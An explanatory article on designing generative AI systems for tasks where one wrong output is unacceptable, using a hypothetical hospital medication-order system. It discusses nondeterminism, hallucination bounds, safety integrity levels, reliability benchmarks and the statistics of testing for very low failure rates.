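# Designing generative AI systems for tasks where a single wrong output is unacceptable

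## What does it mean for a single wrong output to be unacceptable?

Generative AI systems produce new text, code, images or other material in response to a request. The best known are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most uses leave room for mistakes, since a user can correct a summary, rewrite a draft or test code before relying on it. Tasks such as setting a drug dose, making a large bank transfer or writing a forensic report for a criminal trial leave almost no room, because a single error can cause harm and a nearly correct output may be useless.

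A task is error-intolerant if one wrong output causes unacceptable harm and a partly correct output has little value. Whether the harm is unacceptable depends on how severe the error is, whether someone notices it in time, and whether anyone can undo it.

### A medication order and a marketing draft

If a model gets a running shoe's weight wrong in a product description, the mistake does little harm. An editor will probably read the text before it goes out, and if she misses the mistake, the company can correct the web page in a minute. A draft with three good paragraphs and one bad one still saves most of the work of writing.

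A medication order names a patient, a drug, a dose, a route and a schedule, and every field has to be right. A dose ten times too high can kill the patient even if the other four fields are correct. Once a nurse has given the drug, nobody can take it back, and only some drugs have an antidote. The mistake is also hard to see, because the order has the same layout as any other and the dose may be normal for another patient.

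A silent error is a wrong output that looks correct and raises no alarm. Aviation has a close equivalent called a latent failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines this as a failure that nobody detects and no indicator signals when it happens. Where such a failure could contribute to a serious accident, the FAA expects manufacturers to eliminate it if practical, and otherwise to shorten the time it can stay hidden. The same approach makes sense for generative models. The severity of an error depends mostly on the task, since no software can make an overdose harmless, but whether anyone notices the error in time depends on what people build around the model.

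The same model can write the shoe description and the order, so whether an error is acceptable depends on the task and its setting. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan separate tools that assist a person from systems that act directly, and allow the assisting tools a reliability "discount" because someone reviews the output. That discount is justified only to the extent that the reviewer catches errors. Variation in output is a liability in a pharmacy, but they point out that a creative writing assistant would be terrible at its job if it produced the same story every time.

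Average accuracy is a poor guide for these tasks. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a mean success rate gives the same weight to a harmless formatting slip and the deletion of a company's files. It also doesn't distinguish a system that fails on a known kind of case from one that fails equally often but at random. A hospital could route the known kind of case to a pharmacist, but it could do much less about random failures.

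### How a generative model produces an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is a weighted random choice, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called "temperature" controls how random it is.

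A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T) at temperature T. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next token in an order is "5" with probability 90% and "50" with probability 10%. At temperature 0.5 the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, so "50" comes up about once in 82 tries. At temperature 2 the odds shrink to 3 to 1. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token.

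Each pick also constrains the picks after it. If the program happens to pick "50", the rest of the order will tend to fit a dose of 50. This is why a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question at any temperature above zero, as *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) notes in a philosophical argument. Today's models often write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and many can call a calculator or search a database, but the same loop produces that reasoning and those calls. The loop does not guarantee that the finished order matches what the clinician meant.

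In practice, setting the temperature to 0 removes only some of the randomness in a model's output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with the load and affects the order in which the chips add numbers. One user's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

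*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that tiny numerical differences can change which token is chosen when the top tokens are almost tied, after which the texts diverge. In its experiments, changing only the hardware and batch size moved one small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%. In the test behind *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs.

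Some vendors do not let users adjust the temperature. GPT-5 has no such setting, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) measured the variation by running the model three times on the same job, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. The average can stay steady while individual failures change, and individual failures are what matter to a patient.

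Engineers can make outputs repeatable, but this slows the system down. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affects them, which reduced the 80 different outputs to one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar fix. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses the further work needed to get identical results on different types of graphics chip.

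Repeatability is useful, for example for reconstructing an incident, but it doesn't make an output correct. A perfectly repeatable model that misreads a note will misread it the same way every time. Repeatability is also guaranteed only for identical requests, and clinicians word their notes differently. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), an older model, gpt-4o-mini, gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs at temperature 0 when the requests were identical, and in 57% when they were slightly changed.

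### Why the target is never zero

For any technology, safety engineers treat a harm as unacceptable when it occurs more often than a stated rate, and the worse the harm, the lower that rate. A generative AI system is therefore not ruled out of an error-intolerant task merely because no one can promise that it will never err. IEC (2022), an overview from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes many of the world's standards for electrical equipment, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how bad it is, and the tolerable level is whatever a society accepts in a given context. Fowler (2022) observes in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* that even safety equipment that never broke down would leave some risk, because it could not fully deal with every hazardous situation.

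The best-known figures come from civil aviation, where the FAA sorts failures by their effect and sets an allowable probability per flight hour for each class. A major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, may have a probability on the order of 1 in 100,000 or less. The figure is 1 in 10 million for a hazardous failure, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and 1 in a billion for a catastrophic failure, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

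The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the safety standards that British regulators set for the design of Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these. That made the limit for all system faults together one per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this limit equally among them, which allowed each one per billion flight hours. The figure is thus an allowance for each failure condition, and the FAA warns against reading it as a goal for the accident rate.

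In addition to a probability limit, the FAA's guidance requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, almost regardless of how improbable that failure is. Applied to generative models, this rule would exclude any design in which one wrong output goes straight to a patient, however accurate the model is. This seems the more useful half of the aviation standard because a designer can apply it by looking at a diagram, without having to prove a tiny probability.

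Outside aviation, the usual reference is IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates. Fowler gives the bands as follows.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (occasional use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
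| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, explains that the per-demand column is for equipment that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, and the per-hour column is for equipment that has to act more often. A SIL applies to a safety function, meaning a specific job such as opening a valve when the pressure passes a limit, and not to individual components. A vendor who advertised a "SIL 4 language model" would therefore be misusing the term.

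### A hospital with 1,000 orders a day

A hypothetical hospital wants a generative model to turn clinicians' notes into 1,000 medication orders a day, and it will tolerate at most one dangerous order reaching a patient in ten years. The model would produce 1,000 × 365 × 10, or 3.65 million, orders in that time, so at most 1 in 3.65 million can be a dangerous order that reaches a patient.

The target applies to the residual error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong and still take effect after every safeguard. For this purpose, the hospital counts an order as wrong only if it is dangerous. A dangerous order that a pharmacist stops counts as a model error but not against the target. If the model alone gets 1 order in 1,000 dangerously wrong, it makes one such error a day, or 3,650 in ten years, and the safeguards together have to stop all but one of them.

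Rabanser and colleagues suggest that AI agents acting on their own in high-stakes settings need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unreliability stops being an issue. Even 99.999% is too low here, because it would let through about 36 dangerous orders in the decade if every error were dangerous.

The hospital's target compares differently with the SIL table depending on whether it is expressed per hour or per order. One event in ten years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, slightly looser than SIL 1, the weakest level. The same target is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per order, which someone who mistakenly used the per-demand column would place far beyond SIL 4. The per-order figure is much smaller because the hospital handles many orders an hour.

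The target rate of 1 in 3.65 million is a long-run average, so meeting it would not guarantee at most one dangerous order in ten years. If dangerous orders reached patients independently and at exactly that rate, the hospital would have a 37% chance of seeing none in the decade and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. To be 95% sure of at most one, it would need a rate of about 1 in 10 million. A hospital board should understand this before adopting the target.

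The hospital does have one large advantage over an aircraft in flight, because most orders have an obvious safe state, meaning a condition the system can fall back to in which no harm follows. In this state, the software issues nothing and a clinician writes the order by hand. A fail-safe system is one whose failures lead to a safe state. The software can also enter a safe state deliberately through abstention, which means declining to produce an output and handing the case on.

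Some equipment, such as flight controls, is dangerous to stop. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* cites a note in IEC 61508 that certain safe states exist only while the equipment is under continuous control. Such equipment has to be fail-operational, meaning it is built to keep working after a failure. A few of the hospital's orders come close to this, since a patient in an emergency may not be able to wait for a clinician to find time to retype a prescription.

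Software that abstained on all 1,000 orders would meet the safety target but save nobody any work, so the hospital also needs to specify how many orders a day its clinicians can take back from the software.

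## Why do generative models still make errors, and how often?

The hospital example assumed that a model working alone gets 1 medication order in 1,000 dangerously wrong. Judging whether that is a fair guess requires knowing why models make errors and how often current models do. Theory partly explains the causes, but the rates have to be measured.

### Writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one

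Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large collection of text, which yields a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and, they hope, make fewer things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining leads to hallucinations (fluent, plausible falsehoods) even if every document in the collection is true.

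Their proof turns writing into a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid. Take all the plausible statements a model might produce and sort them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half the test items come from the true training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can sit this test, because it gives every statement a probability. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise it fails. The theorem then says:

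error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text.

A numerical example shows why this holds. Suppose the test wrongly passes 3% of all possible errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it must write one of them more than 3% of the time. Suppose the test also wrongly fails 10% of the true training text. If the model matches the text well (δ is near zero), then about 10% of what it writes also fails the test. Hardly any of this can be valid, because each valid statement that fails has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and together they have at most |V|/|E|. The rest are errors. The model therefore writes errors at least 13% of the time, less the two corrections, |V|/|E| and δ. The factor of 2 arises because each kind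 of mistake affects only half of the test items, which makes the model's error rate on the test 6.5%.

The correction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with dates and doses. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so this version of the bound gives no information about the error rate. The other correction, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training text give to the statements that pass the test. Pretraining tends to shrink δ because training would scale those probabilities up or down if that made the model imitate the text better.

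Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ "calibrated". Calibration usually means a different property, that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### What birthdays show about rare facts

The inequality is informative only if one knows how hard the test is. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so learning a million of them does not help a model predict the next one. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong.

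If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of future questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. This estimate uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If you remove one birthday at random from the collection, the chance that it appears nowhere in the remaining text is the share of birthdays that appeared once. The estimate does not mean that the model forgets whatever it has read only once. When asked about a birthday it has never seen, a model that imitates confident text will tend to supply a date anyway, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

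Statisticians call the share of unseen cases the missing mass. *Innovation* (2026) concludes from an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model must hallucinate once the missing mass exceeds a small error term, and that its hallucination rate will roughly equal the missing mass.

The full theorem adds corrections that the 20% example leaves out. With N training examples and a share s of them seen once, it guarantees with 99% probability that the error rate is at least

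s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, |E| is 364, the number of wrong dates for each person, so the second term lowers the bound by about half a percentage point. The third term depends heavily on N. With 100 million examples it subtracts 1.5 points, leaving a guaranteed minimum error rate of about 18%, while with 1 million it subtracts nearly 12 points and the minimum drops below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the bound, achieving an error rate of about 20.1% with 100 million examples.

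Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears many times in their training text. But in May 2025, the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it.

The birthday result matters less for the hospital than it may seem to, because software can copy arbitrary facts such as a patient's weight and allergies from the patient's record into the prompt. The danger is in facts the model has to recall, such as the dose of a drug for a rare disease that the training text mentions once or never.

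Models can also make errors unrelated to rare facts because they are the wrong kind of model for the task. Older "trigram" models chose each word based only on the previous two. Such a model has no way to determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind". If half the sentences start with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

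When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, partly because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Errors can also come from problems that are too hard to compute, inputs unlike the training text, and falsehoods in that text. Giving a model a search engine helps with missing facts but may not help with miscalculations.

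The theory also leaves out errors that depend on information missing from the prompt. If a clinician's note omits a penicillin allergy, a model that reads the note perfectly may still write an order for penicillin that kills the patient.

### Are hallucinations inevitable?

The lower bound applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the wider claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it imitates ordinary text poorly, so δ is large and the theorem does not constrain it. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, says that real models will never reach 100% accuracy because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain from those questions instead of hallucinating.

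Developers could in principle remove most hallucinations in post-training. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that hallucinations persist partly because tests reward lucky guesses and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They argue that no language model can learn every computable function, so any model used as a general problem solver must sometimes hallucinate. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) extend this argument in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* and conclude that a model that never hallucinates is mathematically impossible.

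The core of the argument is a technique called diagonalization. We number all possible models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. We then define the "true" answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that every model is wrong about infinitely many questions, but their printed proof contains a small mistake. It assigns question k to the model numbered "k mod (k+1)", which is always k, so it still guarantees only one error per model. This is easily fixed by assigning the questions to models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that each model gets infinitely many questions.

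The result is correct, but it has little bearing on any particular task, because the proof uses a truth constructed to contradict the models. The right dose of a drug, for example, does not depend on a model's output.

Mohsin and colleagues' second argument uses a real question, whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. A model forced to answer yes or no must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, someone could add a table of corrections and obtain the program that Turing ruled out.

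*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) points out that a model can get infinitely many questions wrong and still rarely make an error in use. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 22 questions correctly gets infinitely many wrong, but it errs about once in 4.2 million uses, which would satisfy the hospital's limit of 1 in 3.65 million. The paper proves that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good data and suitable algorithms. It does not show that the probability is near zero for any existing model.

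Like the hospital's software, any system can avoid errors by always abstaining, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. Some areas of mathematics have a hard limit. For a formal theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no program can always give a reply while saying yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. This limit doesn't apply in simpler settings, such as arithmetic with addition only, where an algorithm can settle every question.

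Medication orders are among the simpler settings. A hospital stocks a finite number of drugs and strengths, and its notes have a maximum length, so in principle a table could hold the right order for every possible note, with "ask the clinician" wherever the note is unclear. Nobody could build such a table, but the fact that it could exist shows that the hospital's obstacles are practical. As Imamura says of the simpler settings, the existence of an algorithm is no evidence that a deployed model will answer correctly.

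### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures to separate what a model can do from what it does reliably. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model gets a task right 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, and pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

The same 90% could come from a model that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. In that case, pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. The difference between the two measures therefore shows how much a model's results vary from one attempt to the next.

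Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, suits work in which someone can recognise a correct attempt, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The hospital needs a measure more like pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct, with k in the millions.

The most recent large test of this kind, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), gave 18 models from leading companies 544 short questions that most people find easy. The questions use text and images and cover 20 basic skills, such as counting objects and following simple instructions. They form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four for each question, according to the news report *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*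 (Faisal, 2026). The models could not search the web or run code.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they solved every family when one success was enough. When every answer had to be right, they passed 85.8% of the families on average, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%, the highest being OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

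Astra's errors were very unevenly spread. It got 97.8% of single tries right. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4%, so its errors must have clustered in about ten families, where it got roughly three answers in ten wrong. If a hospital can recognise such clusters, it can route those cases to a pharmacist.

Vision errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. According to Faisal, misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. One task was to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. A hospital can avoid most of this problem by giving a model typed notes instead of photographs of handwritten charts.

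The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because each original question was included only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong within four attempts. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, an error rate about four times Astra's, although at least three out of four raters got each original question right. The exam is better evidence that errors persist in the best models than of how often they would occur in a pharmacy.

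Accuracy per field is also misleading for medication orders, because the figure that counts is the share of orders with every field correct. Vietnam's school-leaving exam illustrates the difference, because some of its questions consist of four true-or-false statements, and judging three of them correctly earns only half a point. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, tested eight models on these questions. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, judged 92.6% of the statements correctly but got only 81.0% of the questions completely right. If its errors had been independent, that second figure would have been about 74%, so here too the errors clustered somewhat.

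### Which parts of reliability have improved?

Testing agents, which let a model act through tools such as a web browser or a booking database, takes more than short questions. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 others with faulty answer keys or instructions. They set the temperature to 0 where the model supported that setting.

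They divide reliability into four dimensions and separate these from accuracy as far as possible. For example, if an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, an agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, while an agent that succeeds three times scores 0.04.

| Dimension | What the tests measured | Change in newer models |
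|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, steps and cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy held up after tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models were already good with failures and formats; modest gains with rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matched the success rate (calibration) and was higher for successes than for failures (discrimination) | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
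| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Markedly fewer violations |

Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents coped well when a tool failed outright, but many had trouble when the user reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

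For error-intolerant tasks, it is important to separate two parts of predictability, calibration and discrimination. A model that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its confidence to decide which tasks to check. Identifying the likely failures requires discrimination, and on GAIA some of the newest models were worse at this than their predecessors.

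The improvement in safety also has a limit. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund or a charge, which is close to the kind of error a bank would fear most.

Two benchmarks are a narrow base for conclusions about a whole industry. The researchers used only one agent design on each and had a language model judge the safety violations. The newest systems in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also a generation older than the leaders in Humanity's First Exam. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the dimensions improve at different speeds than it is of how reliable the best agents are now.

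Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on greater capability alone to make models reliable. A model that is always right is also always consistent, but they say current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Below that level, accuracy alone doesn't show whether failures are predictable or random. They expect models to keep falling short of perfect accuracy because researchers keep devising harder benchmarks.

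In Humanity's First Exam, the top five models were within about 2 percentage points of each other on single tries but 12 points apart when every answer had to be right, which supports scoring consistency separately from accuracy. Better accuracy still reduces the number of errors that other safeguards have to catch, and a model that met the hospital's target on its own would not need a separate consistency score.

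### How errors add up over long tasks

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time. For that job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 50% of the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. These models are highly capable, but a 50% success rate is far too low for tasks where a single wrong output is unacceptable.

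Estimating what the same model could do at higher success rates requires an assumption about how failures arise. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one, that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. The chance of success then declines exponentially with task length. If the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is h hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is 2^(−t/h).

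For a 99% success rate, t is h × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 × h. If h is 27 hours, t is about 23 minutes. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 1.4 seconds |

To fail a tenth as often on tasks of the same length, a model needs a horizon about ten times as long. METR found that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace continued and the half-life model held, each tenfold cut in the failure rate would take about a year.

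The weak point of Ord's model is its assumption of a constant failure rate. Ord fitted the model to one set of software and research tasks and left open whether it would hold for others. Suppose 2% of tasks at every length contain something the AI cannot do, such as reading a certain kind of chart. Its success rate then never exceeds 98%, so it cannot reach 99% even on very short tasks.

Humanity's First Exam also suggests that some failures have little to do with how long a task takes. If a typical question takes a person 30 seconds, a half-life of 27 hours implies about one failure in 4,700 attempts, but Astra failed about once in 45. The comparison is rough because the exam's questions were chosen to be hard for models, rely heavily on images and do not resemble METR's tasks.

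The 99% horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A common generalisation, the Weibull model, replaces the formula with 2^(−(t/h)^c). The failure rate is constant if c is 1, falls as the task goes on if c is below 1, and rises if c is above 1. With c at 0.6, the 99% horizon shrinks from 23 minutes to about 84 seconds. With c at 1.5, it grows to about an hour and a half. All three curves pass through the same measured point, 50% success at 27 hours, so that measurement alone is not enough to choose between them.

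The hospital's orders are among the shortest tasks, where the uncertainty is greatest. If writing an order takes a clinician one minute, the constant-rate formula predicts one failure in about 2,300 orders. The rough agreement with the assumed figure of one dangerous error in 1,000 means little, because the prediction extrapolates from day-long software tasks to a one-minute clinical one and counts every failure, harmless or deadly. The hospital would have to test the model on its own notes to learn the real error rate.

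## Can testing show that a system is reliable enough?

The hospital can learn a model's error rate by running the model on real notes and checking the orders it produces. A few thousand test orders are enough to show that dangerous errors are rarer than about 1 in 1,000. Showing that a system meets the hospital's limit of 1 in 3.65 million would take decades' worth of orders. Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software long before generative models.

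### The rule of three

Suppose each test order has the same chance p of being dangerously wrong, independently of the others. The chance that n orders contain no dangerous error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If np is 3, this chance is e⁻³, or about 5%. So if all n orders are safe, either p is below 3/n or the hospital got a result that had at most a 5% chance of happening. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

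For 99% confidence, the multiplier is 4.6 instead of 3. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses these multipliers to calculate how much failure-free operation each safety integrity level requires. For the hospital, the multipliers give the following numbers.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean orders needed (95%) | Clean orders needed (99%) | Time at 1,000 orders a day (95%) |
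|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 3.65 million | 11 million | 16.8 million | 30 years |

A single dangerous order during the test would raise the number of orders needed from 11 million to about 17 million. A system that is good enough could also fail the test. If its true error rate were exactly on target, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 11 million orders without a dangerous one. To have an even chance, its error rate would need to be less than a quarter of the target.

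Rejecting a bad system is much quicker. If a model gets 1 order in 1,000 dangerously wrong, a test of 3,000 orders has a 95% chance of exposing at least one such error. Even one would be strong evidence against the model, because a model that met the hospital's limit unaided would have less than a 0.1% chance of making any such error in 3,000 orders.

### The case against testing for very low failure rates

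In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing could establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They considered a flight system that may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so one copy would take about 1.14 million years to fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

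Testing can take too long even if developers extrapolate from their progress in fixing bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight standard, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

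Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument the same year about what to expect from a system that has never failed, given no other evidence. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, then after t years without a failure, the chance of another u years without one is t/(t + u). A hospital whose system had run for one year without a failure would have an even chance of a second such year, and a 1 in 11 chance of ten more.

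*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) also explains why debugging brings diminishing returns. Testers tend to find the most active bugs first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each show up only about once in 5,000 years of use.

Testing can show that some systems meet their safety targets. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and 4,600 tests without a failure can support that target with 99% confidence.

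### What prior evidence and fast tests can add

Testers often have evidence about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian methods combine this evidence with test results, and make the least favourable assumption about whatever the evidence does not settle. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work of this kind that combines a failure-free operating record with evidence that the software has no faults.

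Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that a system never makes a dangerous error. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the error rate is barely above the target p, because such a system is the hardest to tell from a safe one. After n clean tests, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the system meets the target as

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−np))

This reaches 95% when np is about 0.75, so the hospital would need 2.7 million clean orders instead of 11 million. If the engineers were only 50% sure at the start, the hospital would need 10.7 million, almost as many as with no prior evidence. A mathematical proof might justify 90% confidence in a short conventional program. It is hard to see what could justify that much confidence in a language model, since even the best ones still get easy questions wrong.

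Fast testing helps more, and Butler and Finelli concede that their argument is weaker for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to their flight standard could take about 16 months. The hospital's software is closer to this case than to an aircraft's controls. If 1,000 copies of the model ran at once and each took ten seconds per order, they would finish 11 million orders in about 30 hours.

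The hospital would still need 11 million realistic notes and someone to check the orders. At one minute per order, a pharmacist would need about 100 working years to check them all.

Some software can be checked automatically. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated set-up at a British defence laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could try all 134 million possible inputs of a small control program within a day, so no statistics would be needed. The hospital could test a simple dose-limit checker this way, but not the model itself, because it reads free text and has far too many possible inputs.

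### Changing notes and changing models

The rule of three holds only if the test cases come from the same mix as the cases in actual use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two mixes must be identical, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode in a piece of software. The combination never occurs in the operating records, so the software looks perfectly reliable, but it will fail for a new customer whose inputs occasionally include that combination.

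Free text allows many more such surprises. The hospital's notes will change when it starts using a new drug, opens a children's ward or adopts a new template. Clinicians may also write differently once they know that software will read their notes.

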